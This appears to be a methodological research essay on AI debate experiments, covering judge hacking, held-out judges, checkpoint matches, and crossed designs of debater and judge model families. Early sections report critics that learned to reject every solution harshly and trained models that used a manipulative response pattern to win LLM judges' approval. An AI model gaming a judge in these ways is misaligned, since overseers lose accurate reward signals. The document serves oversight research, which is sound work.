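Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment, also on mathematics, that trained a Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic. Proposals became more accurate in every condition. With a Llama judge, debate fell between the judge-only baseline and training on known answers, as its designers had hoped. But in the four-turn debates, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 steps, because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

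Accuracy can rise even when the judge rejects most right answers. If it accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, being right still pays four times as well. The two experiments therefore agree that debate training can improve the proposer and disagree about what happens to the judge. They also differ in nearly everything else:

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
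| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debater's starting model |
| Problems | hard for the starting model | nearly all within its ability |
| Reasoning | hidden, with no reported cap | at most 768 tokens at a time |
| Critique | 50 to 150 words | up to 768 tokens |
| Turns | two, or three with a rebuttal | two or four, with the critic always last |
| Judge's question | is the final answer right? | is the proposal valid? (three possible verdicts) |
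| Critic's instructions | honest or adversarial, by run | include a note about seeking the truth |
| Training | all weights, with a proprietary algorithm | a standard policy-gradient method, without full-weight training |
| Debate runs | four, with varied settings | one random seed per protocol |
| Measure of hacking | MCC | share of right verdicts, and of correct solutions rejected |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the easier problems, which they suggest led the other team to handicap its debater with short reasoning. Easier problems could matter because a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can win only by misleading the judge. The length limits are at least as plausible an explanation, since the Gemini critic also dominated when it could write freely. The judge's question may matter too, because a complaint that a solution isn't a complete proof has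 more force when the judge is assessing the whole proposal than when only the final answer counts.

When the debater's starting model replaced Llama as judge in the Qwen experiment, the same kind of hacking appeared, but more slowly and less severely. This means the problem isn't specific to the Llama judge. The two judges differ in both skill and family, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference slowed the hacking.

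Each combination of models and rules has only one result, so any row of the table, or several together, could explain the disagreement. The most informative next run would probably keep the Qwen models and problems and add only a 100-word limit on critiques. If the judge stayed accurate, the limit would be the likely reason. If it didn't, the models, the problems and the judge's question would remain possible explanations.

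### When the judge learns too

Image experiments in 2026 used no language models. A small neural network classified a picture from four of its 36 cells. In consultancy, an agent named a class and chose the four cells that best supported it. In debate, an opponent chose half of the cells. The agents were search procedures, so neither writing style nor model family could affect the outcome.

The first judge learned from randomly chosen cells and then stayed fixed. As the consultant's search became stronger, the judge's accuracy at naming the true class fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six versions of three datasets. Under debate, its accuracy stayed roughly level. At full search strength, accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was only 0.4 to 2.9 points when each protocol used its best search strength.

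The researchers then trained judges on the evidence that each protocol produced, and debate's advantage nearly disappeared. When judges could see the proposed class, the agent named the right handwritten digit 94.4% of the time under consultancy and 94.1% under the best version of debate. On one set of clothing pictures, debate was more accurate by 0.8 percentage points.

In these experiments, debate mostly helped by keeping a judge accurate when it had never learned how agents select evidence. The same could be true of the Gemini experiment, where the main benefit was also to keep a fixed judge accurate. But four cells of a picture leave little room for an argument, and a critic may help more when the judge has to assess long solutions. Training the judge also required the true labels, but an experiment with known answers could add a condition in which the judge learns from each protocol's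 transcripts.

### A judge that gives no rewards

Rescoring saved debates is also the most direct check for judge hacking, as long as the held-out judge never supplies a reward and sees debates from every stage of training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used an early version of this check in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate QuALITY questions, using a GPT-4-Turbo judge fine-tuned on human verdicts. The judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved, but showed no such trend with trained consultants. Its accuracy averaged 77% with debate and 75% with double consultancy, so the rebuttals themselves added little.

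Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score arguments from different stages of training. The win rates under GPT-4o correlated with those under the training judge at 0.98 for debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned habits that suited the training judge in particular.

The check has two weaknesses. Both judges were OpenAI models, and the Llama debaters had learned partly from GPT-4 transcripts, so the debaters weren't fully independent of the judges' model family. A correlation also shows only that win rates under the two judges rise and fall together. If win rates rose from 30% to 70% under one judge and from 48% to 52% under the other, the correlation could still be close to 1.

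It is better to compare the size of the changes:

excess gain = (rise in win rate under the training judge) − (rise in win rate under the held-out judge)

Both rises are measured on the same debates, so a judge that is always stricter doesn't affect the result unless its win rates are near 0% or 100%. In the example above, the excess gain is 40 − 4 = 36 points. The held-out judge should come from another family and be about as capable as the training judge, because a much stronger judge might resist the debater's tricks just because it is more skilled.

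Both judges may share the same weakness, so a small excess gain doesn't prove honest improvement. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general writing and instruction-following tasks, using Qwen3 models as judges and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as an outside evaluator. When the Qwen3 judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also scored very well with the outside evaluator, but they did so with a manipulative response pattern. The same pattern worked when GPT-4.1 was the judge, and a small Llama model using it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

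The Qwen judges had learned to judge by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so gpt-oss-120b was not an independent evaluator. GPT-4.1 wasn't used to train them, but it has the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. An experimenter therefore has to check how the training judge was made as well as which company released it.

Known answers therefore remain necessary. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger held-out judge as a substitute for the truth on tasks without clear answers. Researchers could first test this judge on mathematics, where they can check whether it detects the hacking that the answer key reveals. They should not use the answers in training or to choose a checkpoint. Reporting final as well as peak accuracy shows what someone would get without an answer key to pick the best checkpoint.

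Testing debaters on new questions is no substitute for testing them with a new judge. Kenton and colleagues found that the generalisation gap, the difference between rewards on training problems and new ones, was smaller when rewards came from the judge than when they came from known answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a trick that fools the judge on one problem will also work on the next. A small generalisation gap, like those in DebateQD, is therefore no evidence that the debaters haven't exploited the judge.

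### Matches between checkpoints

In self-play, the proposer's win rate can stay at 60% throughout training because neither side is learning or because both are improving equally fast. Checkpoint cross-play distinguishes these cases. The experimenter saves the model at regular intervals and has a proposer from one checkpoint debate a critic from another. If later proposers beat the same saved critic more often, the proposer has improved at winning.

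Kenton and colleagues matched each checkpoint with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one, but matches against near neighbours can miss a slow cycle. Arnesen and colleagues played a full round robin, in which their first checkpoint won 31% of its debates and the last won 67%. A compromise that needs fewer matches than a round robin is to play every checkpoint against the same few early, middle and late opponents.

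These matches still measure success with the training judge. Experimenters should also score them with the held-out judge, and use the known answers to check whether a stronger critic is rejecting more wrong solutions or rejecting more solutions regardless of whether they are correct.

### Repeating the whole run

Thousands of test answers from one training run are weak evidence of what a second run would produce. Kenton and colleagues pooled the answers from several runs and estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because repeated answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If the true standard error were twice their estimate, the probability would be about 93%. Debate recovered 45% of the gap, but even without this correction, the published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 15 points on that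 figure.

Variation between runs matters as well. If individual runs typically differ by one point, the difference between an average of four debate runs and an average of three baseline runs has a standard error of

√(1²/4 + 1²/3) = 0.76 points

and a lead of 2.1 points is convincing. If runs differ by two points, the standard error is 1.5 and the lead could easily be luck. The four debate runs also used different word limits or instructions, so none of them was an exact repeat, although Kenton and colleagues report that they varied about as much as the baseline runs did.

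More runs against Flash Lite would make the result more certain only for that judge. A team that can do six debate runs and six baseline runs would probably learn more by using three judges from different families, with two runs of each protocol per judge.

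## Crossing protocols with models to separate their effects

Testing debate with three judges shows whether its advantage varies by judge. But if every debater comes from one family, the results can't show whether the advantage also depends on the debaters, or on whether debater and judge are related. An experimenter can test for both with a full factorial design, which runs every protocol with every combination of debater family and judge family on the same questions.

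### A worked example

Suppose a team has two model families, A and B. It runs consultancy and debate with all four combinations of debater and judge, and both sides of each debate are copies of the same model. The accuracies are invented.

| Debater | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60% | 74% | 14 |
| A | B | 64% | 68% | 4 |
| B | A | 63% | 67% | 4 |
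| B | B | 61% | 73% | 12 |

Debate gains 13 points on average when the debater and judge share a family, 4 points when they don't, and 8.5 points overall.

A team that had only family A would have measured the top row and reported a gain of 14 points, and a team that had only family B would have reported 12. The two studies would seem to confirm each other, but both gains are at least three times the gain either debater achieves with the other family's judge.

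A related judge is 3 points less accurate than an outside judge in consultancy (60.5% against 63.5%) but 6 points more accurate in debate (73.5% against 67.5%). A family bonus for a lone consultant could explain the 3-point loss, but it doesn't explain the 6-point gain well, because the bonus should mostly cancel in self-play. Perhaps related judges follow their relatives' arguments more easily.

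### The regression

A regression puts the same comparisons into one equation, which becomes necessary once there are more than two families or some data are missing. Each factor gets the code +½ or −½. P is +½ for debate, D is +½ for debater B, J is +½ for judge B, and S is +½ when debater and judge share a family. As before, Y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Y = β₀ + β₁P + β₂D + β₃J + β₄S + β₅PD + β₆PJ + β₇PS + u_q + error

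The term u_q is the question's own difficulty, which raises or lowers accuracy on that question in every cell.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | How much does debate gain on average? | 8.5 |
| β₂ | How much does accuracy change with debater B instead of A? | −0.5 |
| β₃ | How much does accuracy change with judge B instead of A? | 0.5 |
| β₄ | How much more accurate are related judges, averaged over protocols? | 1.5 |
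| β₅ | How much more does debate gain with debater B? | −1 |
| β₆ | How much more does debate gain with judge B? | −1 |
| β₇ | How much more does debate gain within a family than across families? | 9 |

S compares related pairings of debater and judge with all other pairings. With two model families, S is the whole interaction between debater and judge, but with four families that interaction has nine coefficients and S is a single contrast within it.

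The codes have to be centred on zero, but much statistical software uses 0 and 1 by default. If A were coded as 0 and B as 1, and the product of D and J replaced S, the coefficient on P would be the gain for debater A with judge A, and the team would still report 14 points as the effect of debate despite having run the full design.

The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. A debater that rises from 50% to 61% gains more than twice as many percentage points as one that rises from 85% to 90%, but both gain about 0.45 in log-odds. Log-odds suit right-or-wrong verdicts better, especially near 100%, but percentage points are easier to interpret, so it makes sense to report both and name one as primary.

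Interactions also take more data than averages. With 200 questions and one verdict per question in each cell, each gain in the example would have a standard error of about 4 points. The average of all four gains would have a standard error of 2 points, but β₇, a difference between two averages of two, would have one of 4. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ in 80% of experiments:

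n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance per question) / δ²

By this formula, detecting a 9-point interaction takes about 310 questions, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 1,000.

### Interactions in published data

Jiang and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. Their collaborative protocol beat debate by 4.3 points when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the speakers, and by 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 were. Across the 12 combinations of dataset, judge and speakers, the gap ranged from −6.8 to +27.5 points. However, they tested each pair of speakers on the questions that pair disagreed about, so the 17-point difference combines the effect of changing the models with the effect of changing the questions.

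The comparison of judges is cleaner because it keeps the first pair of speakers and the same questions. The collaborative protocol led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. These differences average almost zero, which would misleadingly suggest that the choice of protocol has no effect.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports no difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, because debate helped when the judge started with the right answer and hurt equally when it started with the wrong one.

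### Questions and models are both samples

Psychologists met the same problem decades ago. A memory researcher tests a sample of people on a list of words and wants to draw a conclusion about memory for words in general. If the analysis allows for differences between people but not between words, a result can look significant and then disappear with another list. Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows how large the resulting biases can be and proposes correcting them with mixed models, which are regressions that treat both the people and the words as samples.

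A factor is fixed if the conclusion covers only the levels in the experiment, and random if those levels stand in for others that the researcher could have used. Debate studies usually treat questions as random and models as fixed. Treating models as fixed supports claims about the models tested, but not about language models in general.

Suppose that a study measures debate's gain with judges from three families so precisely that sampling error is negligible, and the gains are 2.5, 8.5 and 14.5 points. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 6. If the families are a random sample, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth family is

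8.5 ± 4.30 × 6 × √(1 + 1/3) = −21 to 38 points

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because only three numbers are available to estimate how much families differ. More verdicts wouldn't narrow this interval. Eight families with the same mean and spread would narrow it to between −7 and 24 points.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the same thing with simulated grades for language learners' writing. Three models graded 120 answers under four versions of the instructions, five times each, giving 7,200 ratings. The interval for the variance between repeated runs was 0.104 to 0.112, while the interval for the variance between models' average grades was 0.020 to 4.136, with an upper end about 200 times the lower.

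More questions run into a ceiling for the same reason. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied rankings of AI agents, where each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Most models' scores depend on the scaffold, and each benchmark in their main dataset used only two or three. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks it rises only to

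ceiling = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a)

where σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and there are two scaffolds, the ceiling is 0.67. In the actual data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Judge families probably limit debate experiments in much the same way.

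Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that with few stimuli, statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) levels off below 100% however many people take part. They recommend enlarging the smaller sample in most cases. In debate experiments, that is nearly always the sample of models. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems but only three pairings of debater and judge, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested five debater models with a single judge.

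For a fully crossed design, the variance of the average gain is roughly

τ_D²/n_D + τ_J²/n_J + τ_Q²/n_Q

plus smaller terms for particular combinations and for noise in single verdicts. Here n_D, n_J and n_Q are the numbers of debater families, judge families and questions, and each τ is the standard deviation of debate's gain across that factor. Suppose that the debater's family makes no difference, τ_J is 6 points and τ_Q is 30. With three judge families and 200 questions, the standard error is 4.1 points. Using ten times as many questions reduces it to 3.5, while using twice as many judge families reduces it to 3.2.

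### Clustered errors and random effects

A crossed design produces many verdicts on each question, and they aren't independent, since a confusing passage can mislead several judges at once. Clustered standard errors account for this dependence. If the verdicts on a question always agree, they count as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, each counts fully. In Miller's examples from reading tests, clustering by passage tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H. QuALITY also has several questions per story, so a debate study that uses it should cluster by story.

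Comparing the protocols question by question makes the comparison more precise. The researcher subtracts the consultancy score from the debate score on each question and averages the differences, which removes the effect of question difficulty common to both protocols. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does both calculations from a table with one row per item.

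Clustering by question shows how much a result might change with new questions and the same models. Awuni and colleagues calculated their interval for same-family preference by resampling prompts, so it doesn't allow for a change of models, and the lower estimate without the Qwen judge falls well outside it. The intervals in Elasky and colleagues' study don't allow for a change of models either, because the study resampled problems within each pairing.

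To allow for new models as well, a mixed model gives each judge family and each question its own gain:

gain for judge family j on question q = β₁ + h_j + v_q

The model treats the h_j and v_q as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. It includes a term of the same kind for debater families. The difficulty term u_q in the earlier regression isn't enough because it lets questions differ in difficulty but not in how much debate helps. In a reanalysis of studies of automatic grading, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that models with only this simpler kind of term could lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

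With only two or three model families, a random-effects estimate of how much families vary is nearly useless. Listing each family's gain and limiting the claim to those families is more honest. Kishore gives the same advice. Treating the three simulated models as fixed raised the reliability of their averaged grades from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to those three models.

Even a dozen families wouldn't be a random sample. Researchers choose models they can afford and access, and developers train on overlapping data and sometimes on one another's outputs. A new family might resemble the old ones more closely than the formula assumes, or it might use a new training method and differ more. The interval is still a better guide than one that leaves out differences between families.

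### What a full cross costs

Consider four debater families, four judge families, two protocols and 200 questions, with both speaking orders and both assigned answers.

- **Debates:** 4 families × 200 questions = 800 transcripts. One debate covers both answers, because two copies of the model defend them. If the turns are simultaneous, the judge can read the same transcript in both orders.
- **Consultancies:** 4 families × 200 questions × 2 answers = 1,600 transcripts. There is no second speaker, so each judge reads each transcript once.
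- **Verdicts:** 4 judges × (800 × 2 + 1,600) = 12,800.

The design requires 2,400 transcripts. If judges could ask questions, each judge would need its own transcripts, and the total would be 9,600. Sequential debates would need a separate transcript for each speaking order, which would add 800. With three rounds of argument, the debates require 4,800 arguments in total, as do the consultancies.

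A fifth judge family would add 3,200 verdicts and no transcripts, while a fifth debater family would add as many verdicts plus 600 transcripts. The judge-alone baseline, with the answer options shown in both orders, needs only 1,600 more verdicts.

Testing different model families against each other takes many more debates than testing each family against itself. Four families make six pairs, and each pair has to swap sides, which adds 2,400 debates and 19,200 verdicts. Researchers need these debates only if they are studying mixed debaters or judges' preferences between debaters.

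### Cheaper designs

The easiest way to improve a one-family study is to add a judge from another model family. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) takes this approach, with a Mistral judge in the main experiment and a Llama judge as a check. The judge also chose between two drafts of each turn, so replacing it changed the transcripts as well as the scores. Having each judge score the same saved transcripts avoids this problem.

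In the worked example, testing debater A with an outside judge, judge B, would have shown its gain falling from 14 points to 4. This is a useful warning, but its cause would be unclear. Judge B might be bad at using debates in general, or only those by family A. Only the bottom row of the table, where judge B gains 12 points with its own family, favours the second explanation. Getting that row requires debater B, and so the full two-by-two cross.

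A Latin square includes all four families in both roles but has only one judge read each transcript. The experimenter divides the questions at random into four blocks and assigns the judges like this:

| Questions | Debater A | Debater B | Debater C | Debater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | judge A | judge C | judge D | judge B |
| Block 2 | judge D | judge B | judge A | judge C |
| Block 3 | judge B | judge D | judge C | judge A |
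| Block 4 | judge C | judge A | judge B | judge D |

Each judge appears once in every row and column, and each block contains exactly one related pairing. The most obvious Latin square, which starts with A, B, C, D and shifts by one place in each row, breaks the second condition because it puts all four related pairings in block 1. If the 50 questions in that block happened to suit debate, the results would show a family effect that didn't exist.

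The square cuts the number of verdicts to a quarter and still uses every question. But no two judges read the same transcript, so differences between judges include differences between debates. Each pairing also has only 50 questions, which doubles the standard error of its estimated gain. The design therefore works well for estimating the average gain over four families, but it is poorly suited to studying any one pairing.

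The experimenter could instead run the full cross on 50 randomly chosen questions. This takes as many verdicts as the square but a quarter as many transcripts, and all four judges read the same transcripts. However, using fewer questions makes the estimate of the average gain less precise. With τ_Q at 30 points, the questions alone contribute a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 2.1 for 200 questions. The subset should be random because choosing questions that are hard or that divide the judges would bias the estimate.

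| Design | Transcripts | Verdicts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cross, four families | 2,400 | 12,800 | little, apart from mixed debates |
| Latin square, four families | 2,400 | 3,200 | judges reading the same transcripts |
| Full cross on 50 questions | 600 | 3,200 | precision across questions |
| Two-by-two cross | 1,200 | 3,200 | two of the four families |
| One family and one outside judge | 600 | 1,600 | the reason for any difference between judges |
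| One family | 600 | 800 | any evidence about other families |

Three of these designs need 3,200 verdicts. The four-family cross on 50 questions is probably the best of them for a first look at whether family matters, because it has the most families per transcript. The two-by-two cross is better for a team that already suspects a particular interaction and wants to measure it well.

Repeated verdicts from the same judge are usually a poor use of the budget. In Kishore's simulation, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, makes a judge more consistent with itself but doesn't make different judges agree.

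### Matching the design to the claim

All of these designs use the same questions for every protocol.

| Claim | Smallest design that supports it |
|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy for these models | One debater family and one judge |
| Debate helps this judge at all | The same, plus the judge working alone |
| The gain doesn't depend on one particular judge | One debater family and two or more outside judges, all reading the saved transcripts |
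| Debate gains more within a family than across families | Two families in both roles |
| A judge favours debaters from its own family | Mixed debates between two families with sides swapped, read by a judge from each |
| A critic's family matters apart from its skill | Two families as proposer and critic in all four combinations, matched on skill, with a judge from a third |
| Debate helps on average across these four families | A Latin square, or a full cross on a random subset of questions |
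| Debate helps language models in general | Eight or more families in each role, treated as random, with a prediction interval for a new one |
| Training with debate produces more accurate models | Several complete training runs per protocol, checked against known answers and a held-out judge |

The figure of eight families is a judgement, not a threshold. In the earlier example, the interval for the average gain ran from 3.5 to 13.5 points, but even with eight families the prediction interval for a new family included zero. Those results would support the claim that debate helps on average, but not that it will help the next family.

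### What to fix before seeing the data

A crossed design with four debater families and four judge families produces 16 separate gains, which gives researchers many results to choose from. If debate had no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one gain would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The team should therefore name one main comparison in advance, such as β₁ or β₇, and correct the others for the number of tests. Elasky and colleagues used Holm's method within declared groups of tests. This method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

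A team also needs to choose its outcome measure before seeing the results, because accuracy, macro-F1 and the agent score difference can rank protocols differently. If it chose afterwards, it could change debate's lead even though the verdicts stayed the same. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that their measure, the agent score difference, is equivalent to judge accuracy in simultaneous debates between identical debaters, but not in consultancy.

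Rules for excluding data matter most when a model performs badly. Awuni and colleagues tried a fifth family, Falcon, whose judge declared a tie in 88.5% of cases, compared with an average of 3.4% for the other four. They dropped it under criteria they had set before calculating any preference scores. Without such criteria, a reader couldn't tell whether a family was missing because it malfunctioned or because it undermined the finding. Debate researchers should also decide in advance how to handle unreadable verdicts and arguments over the length limit. If one protocol produces more of them and they are deleted, the protocols will be compared on different questions. Elasky and colleagues compared formats only on questions with valid results in every format.

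Some choices, such as prompts and word limits, depend on trial runs. The team can make these choices using one set of questions and save another for the final test. Awuni and colleagues assigned 134 of their prompts to exploration and 66 to confirmation before the analysis. The confirmation set gave a preference of 6.2 points, close to the overall 6.7. Similarly, a team could develop its prompts with two model families and hold back a third until everything else is final. One unseen family is a small sample, but its result can't have influenced the design.
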